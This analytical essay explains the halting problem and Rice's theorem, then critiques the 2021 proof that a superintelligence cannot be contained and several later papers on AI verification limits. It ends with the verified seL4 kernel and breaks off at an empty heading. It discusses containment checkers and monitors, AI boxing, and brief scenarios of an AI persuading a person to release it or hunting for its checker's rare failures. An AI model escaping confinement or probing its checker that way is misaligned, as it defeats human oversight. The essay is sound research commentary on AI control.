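In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 Turing machines with five states and two symbols seemed to run forever when started on a blank tape, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024. When started on a blank tape, every machine of this size that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, so we can now find out whether one halts by running it for that long.

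Alfonseca and colleagues summarise the halting theorem as "not every program can be predicted to halt (or not)", which is easy to misread as the stronger claim that there is one program on which every checker fails.

### Confirming that a program halts

Waiting for a program to stop can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

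Some endless runs are easy to recognise. If a Turing machine returns to an earlier combination of internal state, tape contents and position on the tape, it will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu note that the difficulty of the halting problem comes entirely from programs that run forever without repeating themselves. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that looks for a counterexample is one of these, since it keeps testing larger numbers. Reasoning can still settle some of these cases. For example, a program that searches for an odd number divisible by two will never stop, because no such number exists.

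Bédard uses the unsolvability of the halting problem to derive a version of Gödel's first theorem. For any sound formal system, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever, though a stronger system may be able to. Suppose instead that a sound system could prove, of every program that runs forever, that it does so. A checker could then run any program while searching through the system's proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or the checker would find a proof that it never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

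### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program is a property of what the program computes rather than how its code is written. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, share all their semantic properties. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem, from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), implies that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

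"Outputs a prime number when started with no input" is a semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. "Has more than ten states" is not semantic, because a programmer can add useless states to a Turing machine without changing what it computes. An algorithm can decide this property by counting the states. "Halts within 1,000 steps" is not semantic either, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing.

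Alfonseca and colleagues leave out this condition when they state the theorem, writing that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable. Taken literally, that would make it impossible to decide how many states a machine has.

The proof shows that a perfect checker for a semantic property could be turned into a perfect halting checker. To find out whether a program T halts on an input x, write a new program that does the following:

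1. Run T on x and discard any output.
2. If T stops, print 7.

The new program outputs a prime if and only if T halts on x. It is easy to write even if nobody knows whether T halts. A perfect checker for "outputs a prime" would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The same method works for any non-trivial semantic property. Suppose a program that always loops lacks the property, and choose a program K that has it. Write a new program that first runs T on x and then, if T halts, runs K on the new program's own input. If T halts on x, the new program computes the same thing as K, so it has the property. If T runs forever, so does the new program, and it lacks the property. If a program that always loops does have the property, choose a K that lacks it, and the new program will lack the property exactly when T halts on x.

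Rice explained that no general method can decide such properties, but that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". He also showed that some questions remain undecidable even for programs that always finish. We can find such a program's output for any one input by running it, but questions about all its outputs can still be undecidable. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program T on input x for n steps, and prints 7 if T has stopped by then and 4 if it has not. This program finishes for every n, and it prints a prime for some n if and only if T halts on x. Testing finitely many values of n cannot establish that it will never print a prime.

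### Limits on time and memory

Whether a program halts on a given input within a million steps is decidable, because we can run it for a million steps and see. Whether it halts within a million steps on every input is also decidable. A Turing machine can read at most a million squares of its tape in that time, so it is enough to test every input of up to a million symbols, although there are far too many of these to test in practice.

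A limit on memory also makes halting decidable. A machine with b bits of memory, counting everything that affects its behaviour, has at most 2^b possible states. If it receives no outside input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. After 2^b steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and if it has returned to one, it will loop forever. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem via Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, notes that with limits on both running time and the number of states, exhaustive checking can decide semantic properties too.

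The number of states to check doubles with each added bit of memory. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, but 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The objection that real computers have finite memories is correct, but it doesn't provide a practical way to check them. People who analyse real programs have to use the programs' structure to avoid checking every state.

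The same argument, using a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts, also applies to checkers meant to save time. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and every time limit N, whether the program halts within N steps, and always took fewer than N/2 steps to do so. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. For a large enough N, the program would have time to get the answer and stop within N steps, so the checker would be wrong either way. Therefore, no method can predict every program much faster than running it. But many particular programs have shortcuts. For example, we can tell without running it that a program written to count to a trillion will get there.

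### One program with unlimited inputs

The halting theorem can still apply when people want to know about only one program, as those studying an AI system usually do. A universal Turing machine can imitate any program described in its input, so it halts on that input if and only if the described program halts. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the halting problem for this one fixed machine is therefore as hard as the general problem.

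Brossard gives an example with a more ordinary task. It is a single program, written in C, that takes a polynomial and tries every combination of whole numbers, starting from zero, until the polynomial equals zero. Given

x² − y² − z² − 1,

the program stops when it reaches x = 1, y = 0, z = 0. Given x² + 1, it runs forever. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether such a solution exists. No algorithm can therefore tell, for every input, whether Brossard's program will halt.

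This answers the objection that the only hard cases are programs written to contradict a checker. A polynomial does not refer to any checker, although the proof of Matiyasevich's theorem relies on earlier undecidability results.

The result depends on the inputs being unlimited in length. If the program accepted only polynomials of up to 100 characters, there would be finitely many of them, and some finite table would contain all the right answers. The program must also be able to count without limit, since a counter of fixed size would eventually run out of numbers to try. An undecidable problem can still include many easy cases, such as x² + 1 = 0, which has no solution because squares are never negative.

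### Detecting computer viruses

The computer scientist Fred Cohen applied this kind of argument to computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a program that runs a virus detector on itself. The program infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if the detector does not, so either result is wrong. No detector can therefore identify every virus without ever flagging a harmless program.

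Cohen also observed that for any particular virus, there is a detector that catches it. One of his example viruses had 1234567 as its first line, so a detector only had to look for that line. An attacker could change the line to 123456 to get past the detector. Defenders could then update the detector, and Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving in response to each other.

Even a perfect detector would not solve the whole security problem. By Cohen's definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) acts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which programmers do for good reasons. Someone still has to decide which kinds of copying are harmful, and the theorem does not cover that decision.

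Because perfect detection is impossible, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) presents defensive schemes alongside results on the limits of defence. Similarly, Evans writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice, and Bergstra and Ponse's *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (2004) replaces Cohen's question with a weaker one about the risk of security hazards, which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

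Some errors matter more than others. If a detector flags Cohen's self-contradictory program, it raises a false alarm but nobody loses anything useful, whereas a missed virus can do great damage. A low average error rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep changing a virus until the detector misses it.

### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

A checker can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to answer "unknown". For example, a halting checker could run a program for up to a million steps and answer "halts" if the program stopped, "runs forever" if the program returned exactly to an earlier state, and "unknown" otherwise. This checker always finishes and is never wrong. It is consistent with the halting theorem, which rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes or no in every case.

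A checker that always answers "unknown" is never wrong, but it is useless. The halting theorem implies that any checker that always finishes and is never wrong must answer "unknown" in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the missing answers would give a perfect checker. The theorem does not show how many of the programs people actually write are among those cases.

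We can always improve such a checker. We build q as in the proof of the halting theorem, but make it stop if the checker answers either "runs forever" or "unknown". We then run q on its own code. Either definite answer would be wrong, so a checker that is never wrong must answer "unknown", and q stops. We can now add this case to the checker with the answer "halts". The improved checker has a new q, much as a formal system has a new Gödel sentence after someone adds the old one as an axiom. In both cases, we know the answer only if we have good reason to trust the checker or the system.

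Checkers for other semantic properties can use "unknown" in the same way. For instance, a tool can approve a program only if it can prove that the program never divides by zero, and reject all others. If its proofs are correct, it will never approve a program that divides by zero. It will reject some harmless programs, but programmers can often rewrite them in a form the tool can check.

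## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof concerns a checker that stops every harmful run of a program and allows all the others. A tool that rejects every program it can't clear may be perfectly safe, but it would not "contain" a superintelligence in their sense. They released the proof as a preprint in 2016 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021.

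Alfonseca and colleagues borrow their framing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world ("boxing") or by setting triggers that shut it down. Motivation selection gives it goals that are good for people. The researchers suppose that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and ask whether a computer could carry them out.

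### What "containable" means

In the proof, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and therefore any program.

The machine is containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is "a reason to predict" that they will hurt people, and permits them in all other cases. Two functions express this:

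- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it will not.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE.

The functions are stricter than the verbal definition. A strategy that blocks any AI that has failed a safety test acts on a reason to predict harm, even if the test is sometimes wrong. But Harm, the only function the proof concerns, has to be right about every program and every input.

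The definition also requires the strategy to allow every harmless run, so locking the AI in a vault forever does not count as containing it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates the two demands. Let P be the set of harmless programs, O the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs it does admit. To meet its obligations without admitting anything harmful, the gatekeeper needs only

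O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Alfonseca and colleagues require A to equal P. If people need only a few simple kinds of program, O may be small and easy to recognise. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which a gatekeeper can identify by reading the code.

### HaltHarm

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it does the following:

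1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, run HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I, so computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would reveal whether T halts on I. Since no algorithm can determine that for every T and I, no algorithm can compute Harm. This is their Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

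The proof is correct. Like the proof of the halting theorem, it rules out every kind of checker, including one far more intelligent than the AI. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a checker would have to simulate the AI's run in isolation, but the proof does not depend on this claim.

Pérez-Acle builds on HaltHarm to show that the failure is one-sided, as it is for halting. Simulating a program will eventually reveal any forbidden operation it performs, but no system of machine-checkable evidence can certify all harmless programs and no harmful ones.

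Yet stopping HaltHarm from hurting anyone is easy. Its code contains an explicit command to harm people, so a monitor could let the program run and block that command if the program reached it. The monitor would not have to predict anything, and it would not interfere with harmless runs.

This works only because the harm has a label. A real AI might hurt people through a series of ordinary actions, such as sending emails and ordering chemicals, and nobody knows how to write a rule that recognises every harmful combination. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a forbidden operation is not a model of harm. Defining harm may be the harder problem in controlling an AI, but Theorem 1 takes a definition as given.

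### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which has three parts:

- The superintelligence's program R can simulate a universal Turing machine.
- The possible states of the world, D, include every input that a universal Turing machine can run.
- The language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people in a finite time.

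From this they draw Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" justifies the assumption of universality by saying that R and D are "arbitrarily complex". But complexity does not make a program universal. A lookup table with a trillion entries is complex, yet it can't simulate arbitrary programs. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is universal, apart from the limits of its memory, so a laptop connected to a robot arm fits the assumption about as well as a superintelligence does.

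News reports made the assumption sound stranger than it is. Motherboard asked readers to imagine an AI whose program contains every other program in existence, and ScienceAlert wrote that a superintelligent AI could hold every possible program in its memory at once. There are infinitely many programs, so no memory could hold them all. A universal machine reads a program from its input and simulates it, much as a record player can play any record without containing every record.

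Even if we grant the assumption, the corollary does not follow for every superintelligence. Suppose a machine simulates whatever program it receives and prints "finished" if that program stops. It can simulate any Turing machine, it accepts every input, and its language includes a HarmHumans() command that its own code never uses. No algorithm can predict, for every input, whether this machine will print "finished", but a checker that always answers "harmless" is correct about it for every input.

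Whether a particular machine will do harm is undecidable if its doing harm depends on the result of an arbitrary computation. Suppose a user can tell an AI to run any program and to release a dangerous virus when the program finishes. If the AI would always obey, no checker can predict for every such request whether the AI will do harm. But these requests are no problem for a checker if the AI would always refuse them. The ability to simulate programs is therefore not enough for the proof, which is missing a premise about what the AI would do with the results.

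A weaker version of the corollary does hold. Suppose a harmless superintelligence is possible. For any T and I, a programmer could modify it so that it also runs T on I in the background and calls HarmHumans() if T halts. Each modified system is still superintelligent and does harm if and only if T halts on I, so no single checker can be right about all superintelligent programs. Alfonseca and colleagues describe their result this way in one place, writing that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. The title of their paper suggests the much stronger claim that nobody could contain any superintelligence.

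### The Cambridge reply

CSER replied in February 2021 that people need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Engineers routinely reason about much more complicated software, and have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. According to CSER, it "takes deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. CSER also doubts that a system running arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent, since an intelligent system would choose routines likely to finish and to help with its task.

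The best answer to this reply is that HaltHarm is itself a particular program, with fixed code and varying input. No algorithm can tell for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm, just as no algorithm can solve the halting problem for a fixed universal machine. An AI that accepts any request may be more like HaltHarm than like a program that prints one line.

Hard cases are also easier to write than CSER suggests. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe did not open, but this does not show that it never will.

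CSER's reply therefore defeats the argument in general only if there is a limit on the system's inputs, running time or design. Limiting the length of the inputs makes the problem decidable again, because a finite table then contains all the correct verdicts, but nobody could compile such a table for an AI that reads long documents.

A time limit is more useful. For example, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits the computation in every transaction. A checker can then simulate each run up to the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that, as with halting, no checker that is always right can be much faster than simulation on every program.

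The most promising option is to restrict the AI's design. CSER proposes building the AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A milder restriction would let it run any program, so long as no result could trigger a harmful action. Cloud-computing companies already do something similar with strangers' code, restricting what it can reach without trying to predict whether it will halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate such restrictions and argue that these would make a superintelligence useless for its purpose. They write that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", and give train scheduling as an example. Programmers would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any computation, and it would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not otherwise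 help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The point about programming languages is weak, since a programmer can write "I am not dangerous" in any of them. The point about inputs is stronger. A railway can list in advance most of what its scheduling program will have to handle, but nobody can do the same for an AI fighting a new epidemic. Restrictions can also remove abilities that people want. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of an AI that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. This makes its decision tree decidable, but the AI can't foresee the long-term consequences of its actions. The halting problem doesn't help to answer how much a given restriction would reduce an AI's usefulness, which is a question for engineers.

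Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape of all the machines that have the same number of states and eventually halt. The best six-state candidate they knew of ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting. They reason that if such small machines are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence with vastly more states must be harder still.

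A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. Busy beavers are extreme cases by definition, whereas a program with a million states can be easy to understand if it is designed to be. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves explain that the busy beaver problem is decidable for any fixed number of states, and that the complexity of the algorithm required grows without limit as the number of states increases.

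### Recognising a superintelligence

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also concludes from computability theory that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The argument relies on a version of Rice's theorem that wrongly omits the restriction to semantic properties. This mistake does not affect Theorem 1, which has its own proof, but it leaves the claim about recognising intelligence unproven.

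Nobody would call a program superintelligent if it gave the same answers as a superintelligence but took a billion years over each. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense therefore depends on speed as well as answers, so it is not a semantic property. The physicist Fox (2024), building on Alfonseca and colleagues' work, likewise found that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Even where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a test that is right about every program. People can still learn what a particular program can do by observing it, as chess players did when a machine beat the best of them.

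### The error rate and the headlines

In the 2021 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues make an important concession that is missing from the preprint. They note that researchers make progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a checker that makes one mistake in a trillion programs, which would be a remarkable safety tool.

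If the checker blocked everything it was unsure about, its mistakes could all be false alarms. But as with computer viruses, a low average error rate can be misleading. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a checker that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the offending programs, and one that ran them for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Checkers that ran programs for 128 steps or more missed no offending programs of any length.

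Pérez-Acle then wrote a program against each of eight checkers, designed to do the opposite of what that checker predicted. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time limit was right. The other seven were wrong at every time limit tested. Neither test measures how real AI systems behave, but an AI trying to get past its checker would be more like the programs in the second test.

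The publicity left out the concession about error rates. The Max Planck Society announced in its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, made the same claim in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021). ScienceAlert concluded that the AI is "not containable" because it is impossible to be "absolutely sure" that a program will halt. That conclusion does not follow, since prisons contain people even though nobody can be absolutely sure that a prison will hold its inmates.

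The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards also lists the result as a "credible future hazard". The entry, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, called a containment algorithm "unusable" because it might never finish, and people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. Forbidding the AI to act until the algorithm has cleared it avoids this problem. Some harmless runs would then wait forever, which violates the paper's definition of containment but keeps the AI from acting on the world.

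Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) quotes an email in which Manuel Alfonseca summed up the result more cautiously, writing that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". Five years earlier, he had told Motherboard that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harms humans.

Later academic writers have treated the proof in different ways. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses it to argue that perfect containment is fundamentally impossible, but also repeats the point about a small error rate and recommends managing risks instead of seeking absolute control. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, since no safety measure is perfect. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent advocate of the view that people cannot fully control advanced AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI*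 (2020) that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

### Physical isolation and practical risk

The proof is about prediction, although the word "contain" suggests physical confinement. It assumes that isolation works, because HaltHarm can safely run any Turing machine only if that machine has no connection to the outside world. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the problem by supposing that the AI is in a perfect box, where experts can test it before deciding whether to let it out. In its press release, the Max Planck Society describes walling off an AI as a way of making it less useful, but does not call it impossible.

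People also have other reasons to doubt that an AI can be confined. Bostrom argues that even a minimal channel of communication may be unsafe. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a person into releasing it. Yampolskiy reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement cannot last, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". These arguments concern human weakness and leaky barriers, and they would be just as strong if the halting problem were decidable.

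The proof provides no evidence about practical risk. It would be valid whether every AI ever built was harmless or the first superintelligence killed everyone. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying about it. They doubt that people could reasonably be as confident about a superintelligence, but they accept that this question can't be settled with computability theory.

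The gap in the argument does not make AI safe. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are entirely predictable in principle, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". Pérez-Acle's results on limited memory show that a decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. Harm is decidable for programs that use at most m bits of memory, but a checker that is always right about them needs roughly m bits of memory and, for some programs, a number of steps proportional to 2^m.

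## Undecidability and the verification of AI systems

To contain an AI is to stop it from doing harm, while to verify it is to prove in advance that it will do none. The argument that verification is impossible is short:

1. Whether an AI is safe depends on what it does, so safety is a semantic property.
2. By Rice's theorem, non-trivial semantic properties are undecidable.
3. Therefore, nobody can verify that an AI is safe.

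The first two premises are acceptable if safety has been defined precisely in terms of a program's outputs. Together they imply that no single algorithm correctly classifies every program. The conclusion, however, is about one program, such as the next model a company wants to release. It follows only if no proof exists for that program, and Rice's theorem is no reason to think so. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that doubles any whole number never prints an odd one, even though it has infinitely many possible inputs.

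For any sound formal system, there are safe programs it cannot prove safe, just as there are endless runs it cannot prove endless. Engineers who fail to find a proof can change the program until they succeed, but someone who has to judge whatever program they are given can't do that.

Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, suggests teaching students the more careful lesson that the guarantees of automated verification "can never be total". This is true of a tool meant to judge arbitrary programs, but a proof about one program can still give a complete guarantee for that program.

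### Checking the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of further obstacles to verification. His main argument is a regress in which a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker, the checker needs checking too, and the last checker is usually a person, whose brain nobody can verify. More checking raises confidence, but never to 100%. Since an AI can act as a checker, he concludes that AI is unverifiable.

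The argument that undecidability makes AI systems unverifiable assumes that verifying something means ruling out every possibility of error. By that standard, nobody has verified that there are infinitely many primes. Yampolskiy accepts this and applies his argument to all of mathematics, adding that his own paper is only probably correct. So unverifiability in this sense is no reason to trust a proof about an AI less than any other proof. He also grants that probabilistic methods can give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

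The regress is less worrying when the checker is simple. A proof may run to millions of lines, but the program that checks it can be small enough for several teams to write their own versions and compare the results.

Yampolskiy also quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in verified software, who said that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. But a proof can set limits on behaviour that nobody can predict. For example, a programmer may be unable to predict their chess program's next move but can still prove that it will be legal.

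### All machines and all later versions

One natural objection to applying Rice's theorem to AI is that real machines are finite. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. He then turns to finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. In his proof, he described a complete run of a Turing machine in a sentence that is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts. Gumbau Mezquita treats every possible hardware configuration as a finite structure and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

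This conclusion matters only if an AI needs a guarantee for finite machines of every size, and if a general algorithm has to supply it. A company needs a guarantee only for the machines it will use. Even where people want one for every size, they can often find a proof for the particular program. Long division, for example, can be proved to give the right answer on any computer with enough memory.

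Gumbau Mezquita next considers an AI that rewrites itself using an update rule, which turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for update rules that meet certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

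A counterexample shows that this does not follow. Suppose a heating controller is safe if it always returns a setting from 0 to 100. Every night it replaces itself with a version whose setting for each temperature is one higher, going back to 0 after 100. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version is safe. The update rule can still meet the theorem's conditions if there is some other controller that it would make unsafe and that this one never becomes. The theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, but the conclusion is about the history of one system.

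Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not supervise the first. A supervisor powerful enough to understand the AI would be just as hard to verify, and a weaker one could check only a finite sample of its behaviour. For any such sample, there is a system that behaves well on it and badly everywhere else. This is a sound warning about testing, but a supervisor can also read the program's code and check a proof that it could never have found. He himself describes proof-carrying code, in which each program must come with a proof of its safety. The checker stays simple and fast but, as he says, the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

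### Complex decisions and unpredictable systems

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, is the basis of another argument. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents a single decision by an AI as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy. The theorem states that for every sound formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

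x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.

If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. This program needs only a fixed search routine and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. The complexity of x would therefore be far below n, which contradicts the proof.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. But the theorem is about proving both that a decision complies and that it is complex, and the unprovable part is the complexity. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50, and a decision consists of a million bits of camera data followed by the output "30". Comparing 30 with 50 proves that the decision complies. It may be impossible to prove that the camera data are complex, but certifying compliance does not require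 that proof.

The paper recommends attaching a proof to each decision. This is reasonable advice, but it could not work if the paper's conclusion were correct, because the program that checks the proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Like the containment proof, this argument lacks a premise about what the AI would do with the results of its computations.

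### Zero error and tolerated error

A problem can be decidable and still take too long to solve. Yao argues in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that verifying safety is "coNP-complete". The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which a "no" is easy to confirm. "Is this system perfectly safe?" is one of them, since a single harmful output proves the answer is no. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

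The proof takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and defines a system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input, and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. A fast method of verifying every such system could therefore be used to recognise formulas that are always true, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method of doing that exists.

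The first theorem covers only systems that make no errors. Yao states a second theorem for systems that may make some errors, but it applies only when the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m. If the 2^m inputs are equally likely, an error on one input already produces an error rate of 2^−m, so a lower tolerance allows no errors and the second theorem restates the first.

Yao expects society to demand an error rate of no more than one in a billion from powerful AI, and claims that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold for that range, 2^−m, shrinks as the input length m grows, and is already below one in a billion at 30 bits, or roughly four characters of text. The theorem therefore does not apply to Yao's tolerance for systems with longer inputs.

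Random testing can check a system to that tolerance. If a system passes about three billion independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion, however long its inputs are. The tests must resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Yao replies that a capable AI with bad goals would search for rare failures rather than meet them at random. A system with this error rate that makes 1,000 decisions a second would also fail about every 12 days. These are good reasons not to rely on average error rates, but neither depends on verification being hard.

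Yao applies the theorem to real AI by assuming that a capable system can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, so checking its safety can be as hard as checking any formula. This assumption describes the range of systems someone could build, but it doesn't show that a particular system contains a formula that is hard to check, and engineers can avoid designs that might contain one.

Yao also says that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with capability. Even if P ≠ NP, coNP-completeness implies only that this computation eventually outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size, which can happen without exponential growth.

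Another of the paper's theorems states that safe systems have "measure zero", which means that a system chosen at random has no chance of being safe. In support, Yao reports an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, none would have met it.

### Networks that can approximate anything

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes a geometric argument. A universal approximator is a type of neural network that, given enough neurons, can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a limited range of inputs. Yao calls a point "catastrophic" if a tiny change to the input there causes a large change in the output. The main theorem states that any universal approximator that is useful for real tasks must have catastrophic failures:

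1. Almost every smooth function is full of catastrophic points.
2. Real-world tasks are catastrophic too. The evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a network give a wrong answer.
3. A network can be useful only if it learns these catastrophic functions.

Yao derives sweeping corollaries: no universal approximator can guarantee the safety of another, any AI able to solve the alignment problem must be unaligned, and any system that makes networks fully interpretable must itself be uninterpretable.

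The main problem is in the second line. If someone changes a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, it still shows a panda, so the correct answer has not changed and the task is not catastrophic at that point. The network's mistake shows that it has learned the task imperfectly.

The ability to approximate any function is also a property of a type of network, while each trained network computes only one function. For example, a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. An abrupt change is not always harmful either, since a thermostat that switches on at 20 degrees is supposed to change abruptly there.

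The paper's definition of safety is far from the ordinary one. For the most common kind of network, it counts the places where a neuron switches on or off as catastrophic boundaries, although the network's output changes continuously across them and only its slope jumps. In one worked example, the largest safe network has a complexity of 0.000028. Complexity here is roughly the number of neurons, so a network with one neuron would be unsafe. Yao infers that nothing useful can be safe, but more likely the formula measures something other than safety.

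The corollaries assume that a system able to check universal approximators must itself be a universal approximator, but a program that checks proofs is not a neural network. Yao concedes that networks are useful in practice because ordinary inputs rarely hit the unstable points, though attackers find them easily. This vulnerability to attack is a serious problem for current networks, and the evidence for it is experimental.

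### A program written together with its proof

The constructive reply to all these arguments is to avoid judging arbitrary programs. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra advised programmers to develop a program and its correctness proof together, so that the need for a proof shapes the program from the start.

The best-known large example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the memory and processor all other programs use. It had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 Klein, who led the verification, and his colleagues reported that they had proved that the C code always behaves as a precise specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a proof checker called Isabelle verified it. The work took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that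 other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The verification found 144 defects that earlier testing had missed.

Rice's theorem was no obstacle, because the team needed a proof about only one kernel and could change the code wherever the proof became too difficult. However, the original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

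### Aligned parts that always halt

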